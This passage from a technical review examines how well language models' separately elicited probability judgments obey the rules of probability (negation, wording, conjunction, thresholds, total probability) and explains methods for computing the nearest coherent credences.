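The conditional is true only if P is true and x isn't false, so it can't be more probable than P. Dies and colleagues also use T(given x, P) as a working estimate of the probability of P given x. This is awkward because a coherent model could then never become more confident of P by learning x. They note that their estimate differs from the standard conditional probability for this logic.

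For every model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent, but the nearest coherent numbers were usually close. Dies and colleagues measured the root-mean-square change per number, which is the Euclidean distance divided by 3 because there are nine numbers. The median across models was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words.

The probe itself may produce much of this near-coherence. Dies and colleagues trained it on correct labels, and labelled the conditionals using the same truth table that defines coherence. The correct labels for P, x and the conditional always describe a world, so a probe that predicted them with certainty would be perfectly coherent, even if the model made no use of the information the probe found. The results fit this explanation. The distances were smallest for cities, where the facts are clearest, and they were larger with a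 simpler probe that isn't designed to give calibrated probabilities.

The model must still have supplied the facts, because Dies and colleagues tested the probes on cities, medicines and words that weren't in the probes' training data. The probe's numbers were also somewhat related to the model's behaviour. The researchers counted a belief P as more stable if the probability of "Given x, P" stayed above a threshold for more of the statements x that the model didn't reject. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones shifted more, on average, when a user kept questioning the answer. This happened in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, though the evidence was clear in only 11.

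A second version of the probe used sentences of the form "x and P". Reversing the order to "P and x" changed the probabilities, although the two sentences mean the same thing. The wording of a proposition therefore affects the result even when no numbers are stated.

### Role and context

Even when every prompt contains the same role and background information, a tester still has to decide what that shared text should include.

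Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B's loss fell when they told it how many of the 60 past returns lay in each range, but rose sharply when they told it to count the returns itself, use the proportions as starting estimates and then apply its judgment. Proportions from a correct count are always coherent, so the extra incoherence must have come from miscounting or from the model's adjustments. Naming the company raised the loss a little, and adding a news headline raised it a lot.

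Irrelevant remarks increased the loss even more. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven notes from the person requesting the forecast, and most of the notes raised the loss, in the worst cases about tenfold. The two with the largest effect were "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a note giving the requester's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. A small influence is enough to cause such an increase. If a note moves every answer a tenth of the way towards 0.7, the probabilities of an event and its negation will sum to 1.04 instead of 1, which alone produces a loss of 0.02, ten times the model's usual average.

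The gut-feeling note is not a fair test of coherence, however, because the requester's 70% refers to whichever event the prompt is about. In one conversation the requester thinks that the return will probably be below −1, and in another that it probably won't be. A model that gives any weight to this opinion has different evidence in each conversation, so its answers need not sum to 1. The note about optimism has a similar problem if "this" means the event. Remarks that the requester had drunk coffee, or had a phone battery at 70%, also raised the loss, and this is better evidence of a fault because they have no bearing on the stock.

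The model's own reasoning is also part of the context. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the answers to a given case. Two conversations can therefore disagree because the model reasoned differently in each. A tester can remove this source of disagreement by generating the reasoning once and asking every question as a continuation of it, but the result then applies to that piece of reasoning rather than to the model in general.

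### How many repetitions

Repeating a question and averaging the answers reduces random variation and cannot make the average loss worse. Each list of answers has a nearest coherent list, and the average of those coherent lists is also coherent. Its distance from the averaged answers is at most the average distance between each list of answers and its nearest coherent list.

Averaging may help only a little, though. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B every question five times, and averaging reduced the loss only modestly because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. Most of this model's incoherence was therefore not due to chance. Repeating some questions once or twice is enough to tell whether further repetition is worthwhile.

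Measuring rewording noise requires differently worded prompts, because repeating a prompt word for word doesn't reveal it. Matta and colleagues found that larger samples can make the effect of wording more visible. When they increased the number of answers per question from 4 to 16, the average gap between the frequencies for two wordings of the same question grew by 16%. Andrews argues that giving different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event should count as incoherence. This is reasonable for testing the whole system that users deal with, but a tester interested in the model's underlying estimates would want to average over wordings first.

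### Checks before trusting a score

Mistakes in reading the answers can easily outweigh the incoherence of a good model. Suppose a model gives an event 0.99 and writes "1%" for its negation, but the tester's software reads "1%" as 1. The two probabilities appear to sum to 1.99, and the loss is 0.495 instead of zero. One such mistake in 100 stock-days would add about 0.005 to the mean, more than twice GPT-OSS-120B's actual loss. Andrews and Sarkar accepted only answers in a fixed format with a number between 0 and 1, and otherwise repeated the question. Checking the answers behind the highest losses by hand is also worthwhile, since a neutral/sum loss often depends on two or three numbers.

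Discarding unreadable answers can distort comparisons between models. Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which a model gave a readable answer to all 16 prompts. For Werewolf, a party game about hidden roles, this left 63% of the cases for Llama 3.1 70B and all of them for GPT-5.6 Terra. If the discarded cases were harder, Llama will look better than it should. Comparing models only on cases that all of them completed avoids this.

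Testers need to check the logical relations between events even when they have constructed the events themselves. Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, and found mean losses of 0.007 to 0.008. If the company had left the stock market by then, its return would fall in none of the four ranges. A coherent forecaster who allowed for this possibility would give the ranges a total probability below 1, and the test would wrongly count that as an error. Andrews and Sarkar therefore told the model to assume in every answer that the stock was still trading.

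## Which rules of probability language models break

Researchers have tested language models on each of the main rules of probability, and some models break every one of them when they answer each question in a separate conversation. How often they do so depends on the model, the kind of question and how much room for error the rule allows. Most later tests follow the pattern of two studies from 2024.

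### Sums that should equal zero

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, borrowed a method from research on human judgment. They combined a model's answers into sums that equal zero for any coherent agent. Two of these were

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

and

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 for probabilities involving 24 pairs of events, using a separate prompt for each probability. Half the pairs were about the weather in England on a random day in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold". The rest were about politics and society, such as whether Greece would have left the European Union.

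Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms, like the first one above, averaged close to zero. Sums with one extra added term, like the second, were too high on average, and those with two extra were higher still. People show the same pattern. The larger models in each family had smaller deviations, but none was coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment in which a person imagines N cases, counts the number *x* in which the event happens, and reports (*x* + β)/(N + 2β). The β terms represent a prior expectation that probabilities are near one half. If the underlying probability is θ, the average report is (Nθ + β)/(N + 2β). With N = 8 and β = 1 this is 0.8θ + 0.1, so every probability moves a fifth of the way towards one half. In the sums, the θ terms cancel because the underlying probabilities are coherent. Each added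 term contributes 0.1 and each subtracted term removes 0.1, so a sum averages 0.1 if it adds one more term than it subtracts, and 0.2 if it adds two more.

The theory also predicts that repeated answers vary most when they are near one half, and Zhu and Griffiths found this when they asked each question five times. But the pattern in the sums is weak evidence for sampling, because a model that answered 0.5 to everything would produce a more extreme form of it. Zhu and Griffiths say they cannot use their data to distinguish the Bayesian Sampler from a rival theory in which people misread some of their samples at random.

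The theory predicts that the rule for negation should hold on average, because pulling 0.6 and 0.4 towards one half gives, for example, 0.58 and 0.42, which still sum to 1. It also predicts that only chance variation should break monotonicity, because the pull never changes which of two probabilities is larger. If a model regularly errs in one direction on either rule, those errors need a different explanation.

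### Betting against a forecaster

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, wanted to evaluate forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. They used GPT-4o to turn questions from prediction markets, and questions that a language model wrote from news articles, into groups of questions with known logical relations. They tested most of their forecasters on 5,000 groups covering ten rules, with a separate prompt for each question.

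Their main score is the profit that a trader can guarantee against a market maker who starts with the forecaster's probabilities as prices and adjusts them as the trader buys and sells. The trader's reward for moving the price of a true proposition from *p* to *q* is log *q* − log *p*. For questions without conditions, the guaranteed profit therefore equals the guaranteed improvement in log score, one of the distances compared earlier. For a proposition with probability *p* and a negation with probability *n*, it is

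−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *n*)) + √((1 − *p*)*n*)).

Paleka and colleagues set the threshold for a violation at a profit of 0.010, which is what reports of 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain give. Reports of 0.89 and 0.01 also differ from a total of 1 by 0.1, but they give a profit of 0.057 because the log score penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. A second score, based on the random error of a forecaster who simulates the world a few hundred times, gave similar violation rates for most rules.

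The table gives the share of groups on which OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, crossed the threshold.

| Rule | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P and not-P sum to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Equivalent wordings get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| P is no more probable than what it entails | 27% | 18% |
| "P and Q" lies within the limits set by P and Q | 24% | 23% |
| "P or Q" lies within the limits set by P and Q | 48% | 48% |
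| P + Q = "P or Q" + "P and Q" | 65% | 57% |
| "P and Q" = P × (Q given P) | 41% | 66% |
| Total probability | 47% | 45% |

The negation rule requires an exact sum, whereas the entailment rule only requires two numbers to be in the right order. Someone who answered at random would fail more than 80% of the negation checks and at most half of the entailment checks, so these rates don't show that o1-mini understood entailment twice as well as negation. The difference between "and" and "or" is more informative, because the range of permitted values for any given P and Q is equally wide for both, yet o1-mini's answers fell outside it twice as often for "P or Q".

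More coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Among the forecasters that beat a constant answer of 0.5, the combined profit score had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on market questions and 0.49 on news questions. Error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with the Brier score almost as strongly, at 0.55 and 0.38, so much of the link may only reflect that better models are both more coherent and more accurate. The rule for conditional probability had the highest correlations, at 0.92 and 0.71. The correlations for the negation rule were inconsistent, at 0.60 on market questions and −0.36 on news questions.

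All of these models are now old. Later tests cover newer models, but few repeat the same questions, so it is hard to measure progress on each rule.

### Negation

Filbry and colleagues took forecasting questions about public events from ForecastBench and added negations and other variants. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that a non-Democrat would. It gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. For the same Taiwan questions, Gemma 4 31B gave 15% and 80%, and the older Qwen 2.5 32B gave 20% and 90%.

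Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation from the exact rule as a violation, so even small errors can produce violation rates above 50%. Suppose a model answers in steps of five percentage points, with half its answers right, a quarter one step too high and a quarter one step too low. The two errors in a pair cancel or are both zero in three cases out of eight, so the model would break the rule on 62.5% of pairs, although no answer is off by more than five points.

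Some of the pairs are also not exact negations. In one pair, the first question is whether Elon Musk will "be removed" as chief executive of Tesla before 2027, and the second is whether he will still hold the job on January 1, 2027. If Musk resigned before then, the answer to both would be no, so a coherent forecaster's probabilities for the two events could sum to less than 1.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports the size of the errors as well as their frequency. It compares Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, with Jev, a model built to return probabilities for questions of fixed types. The sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. For Qwen, the average difference was 0.122 when it stated a number and 0.293 when the probability came from its first token. Qwen's stated probabilities summed to about 0.05 more than 1 on average, and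 its token probabilities to about 0.26 less than 1.

Qwen's stated probabilities for a statement and its negation missed a sum of 1 by more than 0.1 in 12% of pairs, compared with 19% for Jev, but Qwen's misses were larger. Qwen put both probabilities above one half, or both below, in 57 pairs, and Jev did so in 32. The rate of misses and the average miss can therefore rank two models differently, even on a single rule.

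The strongest recent models can do much better when the prompt contains all the relevant evidence. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on invented situations. One check was whether the probabilities of a proposition and its negation, or of all possible states of a hidden factor, summed to 1. The median error was at most 0.02 for every model. Forecasts about the real world are a harder test because the model has to select the relevant facts, and may select different ones each time.

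### Equivalent wordings

Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, but a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures". Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B both gave 20% for the first wording and 10% for the second.

Near-synonyms can make this test unfair. In another of Filbry and colleagues' pairs, one question is whether federal courts will "block" restrictions on mail-in ballots, and the other is whether they will "strike down" those restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so a coherent forecaster could give blocking the higher probability, as Qwen did (70% for blocking, 60% for striking down). Gemini and Gemma gave striking down the higher probability, which is hard to defend on any reading, since a court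 that strikes down a rule also blocks it.

Confidence on factual questions also depends on wording. Matta and colleagues tested a Qwen model on 1,500 facts, with two wordings of each, and measured its confidence by how often it gave its most common answer in 16 tries. The average gap between wordings was 0.163. Some of this gap is due to chance, since two batches of 16 tries with identical wording would differ by about 0.14 on average if the model gave its top answer half the time. But if chance were the only cause, the gap would shrink with larger batches, and it grew in the comparison of batch sizes described earlier.

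### Conjunction and disjunction

A conjunction can't be more probable than any of its parts, but in the best-known test of human probability judgment, many people rate it as more probable than one of them. Recent language models rarely make this mistake when tested directly. *OptimismBench* (2026) found no violations in English for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini Flash 3, and rates of 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large. This could be because the models have learned the rule, or because examples of the mistake are common in their training data.

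The probability of a conjunction also has a lower limit, P(A) + P(B) − 1, but tests often cannot detect violations of it. If A and B both have probability 0.4, the limit is −0.2, and no answer can fall below that. *JevBench* (2026), which tests models like Jev, found that the lower limit for conjunctions was zero or less in 84% of its tests. The upper limit for disjunctions, P(A) + P(B), was 1 or more in 76% of them. High scores on these limits are therefore weak evidence of coherence. A better test would use likely events for conjunctions and unlikely events for disjunctions.

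### Deadlines and thresholds

Questions that differ only in their deadline or threshold are a convenient test of monotonicity, because an event that happens by June has also happened by December, and a price above $220,000 is also above $200,000. Real forecasting questions often come in such series. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses a language model to find these series among prediction-market questions and scores forecasters on whether their probabilities are in the right order.

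Filbry and colleagues asked about six thresholds in each of ten series. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. It also gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 at some point in 2026, but a 90% chance that it would close below $140. Gemma 4 31B made the same two mistakes, both times giving 70% for the easier threshold and 80% for the harder one.

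A series of six is a demanding test, since one pair in the wrong order counts as a violation for the whole series. When thresholds are close together, their true probabilities may differ by only a point or two, so a small random error can reverse their order. The reversals of ten and twenty points above are harder to explain this way.

Models differ widely in how often they follow this rule. In *JevBench*, one model kept the order in 21% of tests and another in 96%. The average was 79%, compared with 73% for the limits on conjunctions and disjunctions.

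*OptimismBench* also reports reversals of "dose-response monotonicity" in 28% to 33% of cases for the five models that did well on conjunctions. A dose-response relation usually means that a stronger cause makes an effect more likely. This is often true, but logic does not require it, so a reversal need not be incoherent. The high rate is therefore not comparable with the rates for deadlines and thresholds.

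### Total probability

The rule of total probability links a direct answer to an answer worked out by cases. If some hidden factor has states *z*, then

P(X) = Σ P(*z*) P(X given *z*).

Potash tested whether models obey this rule when they have to infer the hidden factor from evidence. In one example, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the prompt lists how often two of them have been right before. The correct probability that the third source, a newspaper, is careful is 0.258. The probability of closure is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

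Potash asked the model for each of these probabilities in a separate call, then compared its direct answer with the sum computed from its other answers. The gap is the difference in log-odds between the two, after raising any probability below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowering any above 0.99 to 0.99. Near one half, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. Other questions were about faulty machines, or about factual claims with the real names replaced by invented ones. Some prompts stated every relevant probability, and others used only words like "usually". The table covers the questions with an inferred hidden factor.

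| Model | Mean gap (log-odds) | Mean gap (points) | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 7,200 |
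| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 1,100 |

The two best models were not clearly different from each other, but both were clearly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

When the source and machine questions stated every probability, the task was plain calculation and no model's mean gap exceeded 0.055. The gaps were largest on the factual claims with verbal evidence, where a claim is true only if several linked parts are all true. Haiku's mean gap on these was 0.80 and Gemini's was 0.64, compared with 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Verbal evidence was not the main difficulty, because Haiku and Gemini had gaps of only about 0.1 on machine questions that also used words instead of numbers.

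Potash also tested a causal version of the rule. One prompt gave counts of batteries by production line, charging method and later performance, and asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if charged slowly. The answer requires averaging over the production lines, because technicians had not chosen the charging method at random. Almost every direct answer matched the average computed from the model's own component probabilities. In one error, DeepSeek gave the correct component probabilities, which combine to 0.605, but its direct answer was 0.6735, the share of batteries that kept their capacity among those technicians had charged slowly.

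### Separating rewording noise from persistent incoherence

A gap between two answers may be a one-time accident. To check, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that".

Suppose the three gaps for one question are 0.5, −0.1 and −0.4. They average zero, so the model is unstable but has no lasting inconsistency on that question. If the gaps are instead 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25, the model is inconsistent in a similar way each time. The average size of the gap, ignoring sign, is about 0.3 in both cases.

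To separate the two in general, write the gap for question i in wording k as

*r*ᵢₖ = μᵢ + *e*ᵢₖ,

where μᵢ is the part that persists and *e*ᵢₖ is noise with an average of zero and variance σ².

1. The three gaps for a question share the same μᵢ, so they differ only because of noise. Their sample variance (the squared deviations from their mean, added up and divided by 2) is therefore an estimate of σ². Averaging it over all the questions gives a more reliable one, and its square root is the rewording noise.
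2. The mean of the three gaps is μᵢ plus the mean of three noise terms. If these are independent, their mean has variance σ²/3.
3. The square of the mean gap is therefore μᵢ² + σ²/3 on average. The cross term drops out because the noise averages zero.
4. Averaging the squared means over all questions and subtracting σ²/3 leaves an estimate of the average μᵢ². Its square root is the persistent incoherence. If the estimate is negative, Potash sets it to zero.

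GLM and Gemini have the same mean gap of 0.26 and similar noise. From the published figures, the average squared mean gap works out to about 0.106 for GLM, of which noise accounts for 0.094, and about 0.162 for Gemini, of which noise accounts for only 0.083. Rewording the questions many times and averaging the gaps would remove nearly all of GLM's incoherence but only about half of Gemini's typical gap, which would fall from 0.57 to 0.28.

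The contrast is only suggestive, because the estimates rest on 57 questions and the intervals for the two models overlap. Persistence is clearer in DeepSeek, which was almost exact on most questions and repeatedly wrong on a few. About 44% of its mean squared gap persisted across wordings.

Potash used each wording only once, so "rewording noise" includes the variation that would occur even if the model answered the same prompt twice. The three wordings differ only in their opening words, and every conditional question asked the model to suppose that it learns a fact "from a completely reliable check". If a model misunderstands that phrase, the resulting gap will look persistent, though a different phrase might remove it.

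Most of the persistent incoherence was specific to individual questions. Haiku's direct answers were on average 0.14 above its sums, and Gemini's were 0.11 below. These average differences accounted for little of the persistent incoherence, so shifting a model's answers by a constant would not make them coherent.

### Incoherence and error

In each of the seven models, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap exceeded 0.5 as when the gap was at most 0.1.

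Arithmetic guarantees part of this link, because if the direct answer and the sum are far apart, they cannot both be close to the truth. The gap is still a useful warning because one can calculate it without knowing the truth, but one can't tell from it which answer is wrong. When the gap was large, the sum was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini, but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

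### Reasoning and newer models

More reasoning did not make Potash's models more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, and DeepSeek, which came third, used about forty times as many as GPT-6.1 Sol. Models differ in many other ways, so comparisons within each model are more informative. When one wording of a question led a model to reason for longer than another wording, the gap was on average no smaller or larger. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and none was clearly different from zero.

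This result concerns the amount of reasoning in models that all reasoned. Another experiment by Filbry and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning. Gemma 4 31B had to work out which of four invented proteins best fitted a measurement. It gave the two plausible candidates probabilities of 0.643 and 0.357 with reasoning off, and the correct 0.967 and 0.033 with reasoning on. But the prompt contained every number needed for the calculation, as did the questions on which Potash's models had almost no gap.

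Step-by-step reasoning seems to help less with differences in wording than with multiplying confidences. When Matta and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to think step by step, its average error on a rule for multiplying the confidence in two steps of a question fell from 0.244 to 0.144, but the gap between two wordings of a question barely changed, from 0.498 to 0.488.

Filbry and colleagues' coherence tests are limited evidence about differences between generations of models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B are newer than Qwen 2.5 32B and, unlike Qwen, they reason. But they were mostly coherent only within a single chat, and that coherence could be due to their reasoning, their newer training or both. The thresholds also came in increasing order with the earlier answers in view, so to be coherent the model only had to keep moving its numbers in one direction.

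### Competing explanations

Zhu and Griffiths' sampling theory fits the old models' sums but is harder to reconcile with the newer results. It predicts that the probabilities of a proposition and its negation sum to 1 on average, so it does not explain why Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities fell 0.26 short of 1. A prior centred below one half could produce a shortfall, but a different prior would then be needed to explain the same model's stated probabilities.

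Potash's results are a further difficulty. Suppose a model moves every probability a fraction *c* of the way towards one half, and the hidden factor has two states. If the first state has probability *q*, and X has probability *x*₁ in that state and *x*₂ in the other, the direct answer exceeds the sum by

½ *c*(1 − *c*)(2*q* − 1)(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

For the textile plant with *c* = 0.2, the direct answer would be 0.346 and the sum 0.335. The strength of the pull changes the size of the gap but never its sign, so models with similar underlying estimates should err in the same direction on the same questions. But on the factual claims with verbal evidence, DeepSeek's direct answers were on average 0.19 above its sums, while Gemini's were 0.32 below. Potash takes the lack of a common direction as a sign that the errors come from each model's own training.

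Random variation without any pull towards one half would explain violations that average out, which seem to make up most of GLM's incoherence. It cannot explain the persistent incoherence that was clearly above zero in four models.

*JevBench* gives direct evidence that models have difficulty with negation. In 87% of 468 failed tests with negations built from a fixed template, the probabilities for the original question and its negation were on the same side of one half. This would be expected if the models partly ignored the word "not" and answered the original question twice. The share was 51% with more natural negations, so the template's clumsy phrasing may cause much of the problem. Difficulty with negation explains only some of the broken rules, because models also make mistakes on questions about Nvidia closing below $150 or $140, which contain no negation.

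Dependence on wording is the broadest of the three explanations. Logically related questions use different words, so a model whose answers shift with the wording will break every rule at least occasionally. Andrews and Sarkar found that even irrelevant details in a prompt can increase incoherence tenfold. In Potash's data, rewording noise was larger than persistent incoherence for all seven models. But wording cannot be the whole explanation either, since the largest gaps appeared on one kind of task, and some of them remained when the opening words changed. A stronger test would reword the whole question, including the conditional phrase, and repeat each version several times to separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between answers.

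## Computing the nearest coherent credences

One can find the nearest coherent credences by hand for a few common patterns, such as a proposition and its negation. Larger event sets require optimisation software, and some are too large to solve exactly. "Nearest" here means nearest by Euclidean distance unless another distance is named, because moving to that point improves the total Brier score in every world.

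### A proposition and its negation

Reported credences of 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain sum to 1.1, which is 0.1 too high. Subtracting half the excess from each gives 0.55 and 0.45. If the credences sum to less than 1, adding half the shortfall to each makes them sum to 1.

This repair is the same as averaging two probabilities for rain. The model's direct probability for rain is 0.6, and its 0.5 for no rain implies 0.5 for rain, so the average is 0.55. Averaging two probabilities always gives a number between 0 and 1, so the repaired value is always a valid probability.

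Paleka and colleagues derive the matching repair for the log score, which averages the two log-odds instead. If the model gives a proposition *p* and its negation *n*, the corrected probability of the proposition is

√(*p*(1 − *n*)) / (√(*p*(1 − *n*)) + √((1 − *p*)*n*)).

For 0.6 and 0.5 this is about 0.5505, almost the same as before. The two repairs differ more near 0 and 1. An equal split changes reports of 0.89 and 0.01 to 0.94 and 0.06. The log score gives about 0.966 and 0.034, because a move from 0.01 to 0.06 counts as large under that score.

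The same method applies to several wordings of one question. Under the Brier score, the nearest coherent credence is the average of the reports. Under the log score, it is the average of their log-odds, converted back to a probability. For example, reports of 0.7 and 0.4 both become 0.55 under the Brier score and about 0.555 under the log score.

### Partitions

Suppose a model gives probability 0.5 to no goals in a match, 0.4 to one goal and 0.3 to two or more. These sum to 1.2. Subtracting a third of the excess from each number gives the nearest coherent credences. Many people would instead divide each number by 1.2.

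| Outcome | Report | Equal subtraction | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goals | 0.5 | 0.433 | 0.417 |
| One goal | 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Two or more | 0.3 | 0.233 | 0.250 |

Equal subtraction preserves the differences between the reports, and rescaling preserves their ratios. Rescaling doesn't always improve the Brier score. If the match has no goals, rescaling worsens the score from 0.5 to 0.514, while equal subtraction improves it to 0.487.

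Rescaling corresponds to a different measure of incoherence, which here is the agent's rate of loss. It lowers each price by a sixth, and someone who pays $1.20 for bets on all three outcomes loses 20 cents, a sixth of the amount paid. De Bona and Staffel point out that rescaling corresponds to the rate of loss when the prices total more than 1, and to the rate of profit when they total less than 1.

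Equal subtraction needs an extra step when it would make a report negative. Reports of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05 sum to 1.45, and subtracting 0.15 from each would give 0.75, 0.35 and −0.10. Replacing the negative number with 0 leaves a total of 1.1, so the other two must each fall by a further 0.05, to 0.7 and 0.3.

In general, one needs the amount *τ* for which the numbers sum to 1 after one subtracts *τ* from each and replaces any negative result with 0. To find it:

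1. Sort the reports from largest to smallest.
2. For each *k*, add up the *k* largest reports, subtract 1 and divide by *k*.
3. Take the largest *k* for which the *k*-th report is still above the result. That result is *τ*.

In the example, step 2 gives −0.1, 0.2 and 0.15. The third report, 0.05, is below 0.15, but the second, 0.5, is above 0.2, so *τ* is 0.2. Rescaling would have given 0.621, 0.345 and 0.034, leaving the third outcome with a nonzero probability.

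### Deadlines and thresholds

Suppose a model gives a ceasefire a probability of 0.30 by June, 0.25 by September and 0.40 by December. The first two are out of order. Replacing both with their average gives 0.275, 0.275 and 0.40, which is the nearest coherent list.

Pooling can create a new reversal. With reports of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.20, averaging the last two gives 0.30, which is less than 0.35, so all three must be pooled, giving about 0.317. Pooling continues until no neighbouring groups are out of order, with each average taken over the original reports in the group. For the log score, one averages the reports' log-odds instead.

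*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* uses an election example to show that this repair can make a correct forecast wrong. A forecaster gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent forecast is 0.45 for both. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, the repair improves both forecasts. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was already correct, and the repair makes it wrong. The forecaster cannot tell from the two numbers alone which case applies.

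Someone with a reason to trust one report more can give it more weight. If errors in the first forecast count three times as much, the pooled value is 0.425 instead of 0.45. The weights have to come from information outside the reports, such as the forecaster's past record on similar questions.

### The general problem

Most event sets combine several of these patterns. The general method searches over probability distributions on the worlds, using the grid *M* of 0s and 1s and the column of reports *p*:

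- choose a weight *π*ⱼ ≥ 0 for each world j, with all the weights summing to 1
- so as to minimise the distance between *Mπ* and *p*.

For Euclidean distance, one minimises the sum of the squared gaps, Σᵢ ((*Mπ*)ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)². This is a quadratic program. For the sum distance, one adds a number *u*ᵢ for each proposition, requires

−*u*ᵢ ≤ (*Mπ*)ᵢ − *p*ᵢ ≤ *u*ᵢ,

and minimises the sum of the *u*ᵢ. This is a linear program. The largest-gap distance uses a single *u* for all the propositions.

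For the rain and train reports of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, the quadratic program returns the same weights of 0.35, 0.2, 0 and 0.45 as before, which give corrected probabilities of 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.35.

This answer can be checked by hand. Subtracting the corrected probabilities from the reports leaves 0.05, 0.05, −0.05 and 0.05. Adding up these differences over the propositions true in each world gives totals of 0.05, 0.05, 0 and 0.05, in the same order as the weights, where the 0 is for "dry, train late". An assignment is nearest exactly when all the worlds with positive weight have the same total and no other world has a higher one. If "dry, train late" had a higher total than the rest, moving some weight to it would bring the corrected probabilities closer to the reports.

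### Correcting one rule at a time

The method of alternating projections uses the rules of probability instead of a list of worlds. It corrects the credences for one rule at a time, cycling through the rules until the credences converge. Each correction can be as simple as the repairs described above.

The plain version of this method reaches a coherent assignment, but not always the nearest one. Suppose a model gives 0.4 to "it rains and the train is late", 0.3 to "the train is late" and 0.5 to "the train is not late". Enforcing the conjunction rule first changes 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.35 each. The last two numbers now sum to 0.85, so enforcing the negation rule raises each by 0.075. The result is coherent, but the first correction was unnecessary. Enforcing only the negation rule would have given 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, which satisfy both rules and are closer to the model's original numbers.

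Dykstra's algorithm, published by the statistician Richard Dykstra in 1983, solves this problem. It stores the change that each rule made and undoes that change before applying the rule again, so a correction that later steps have made unnecessary gradually disappears.

| | Rain and late train | Late train | Train not late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Plain alternation | 0.35 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
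| Dykstra, two rounds | 0.388 | 0.406 | 0.594 |
| Dykstra, three rounds | 0.397 | 0.402 | 0.598 |
| Nearest | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Dies and colleagues used this algorithm to correct the nine probabilities their probe gave for each pair of statements. They stopped when no probability changed by more than 10⁻¹⁰ in a round, or after 250 rounds, and then checked that the result satisfied every rule to within 10⁻⁷. That check is worth copying because an algorithm that stops after a fixed number of rounds may not have converged.

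For the log score, Paleka and colleagues use a formula for the simplest rules and a gradual method for the rest. In the gradual method, they move all the probabilities at once so that a trader's profit rises equally in every possible outcome, and they stop when no such move remains.

### Too many worlds

Each additional logically independent proposition doubles the number of worlds. Twenty such propositions give about a million worlds, and forty give about a trillion. In Andrews and Sarkar's questions about stock returns, the number of worlds quadruples with each day, because each day's return falls in one of four ranges. One day gives 4 worlds, four days give 256, and twenty days would give more than a trillion.

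Every coherent assignment of credences to *n* propositions comes from some distribution on at most *n* + 1 of these worlds. Because so few worlds are needed, a computer can quickly confirm that a list of reports is coherent when given the right worlds and weights, but finding them is difficult.

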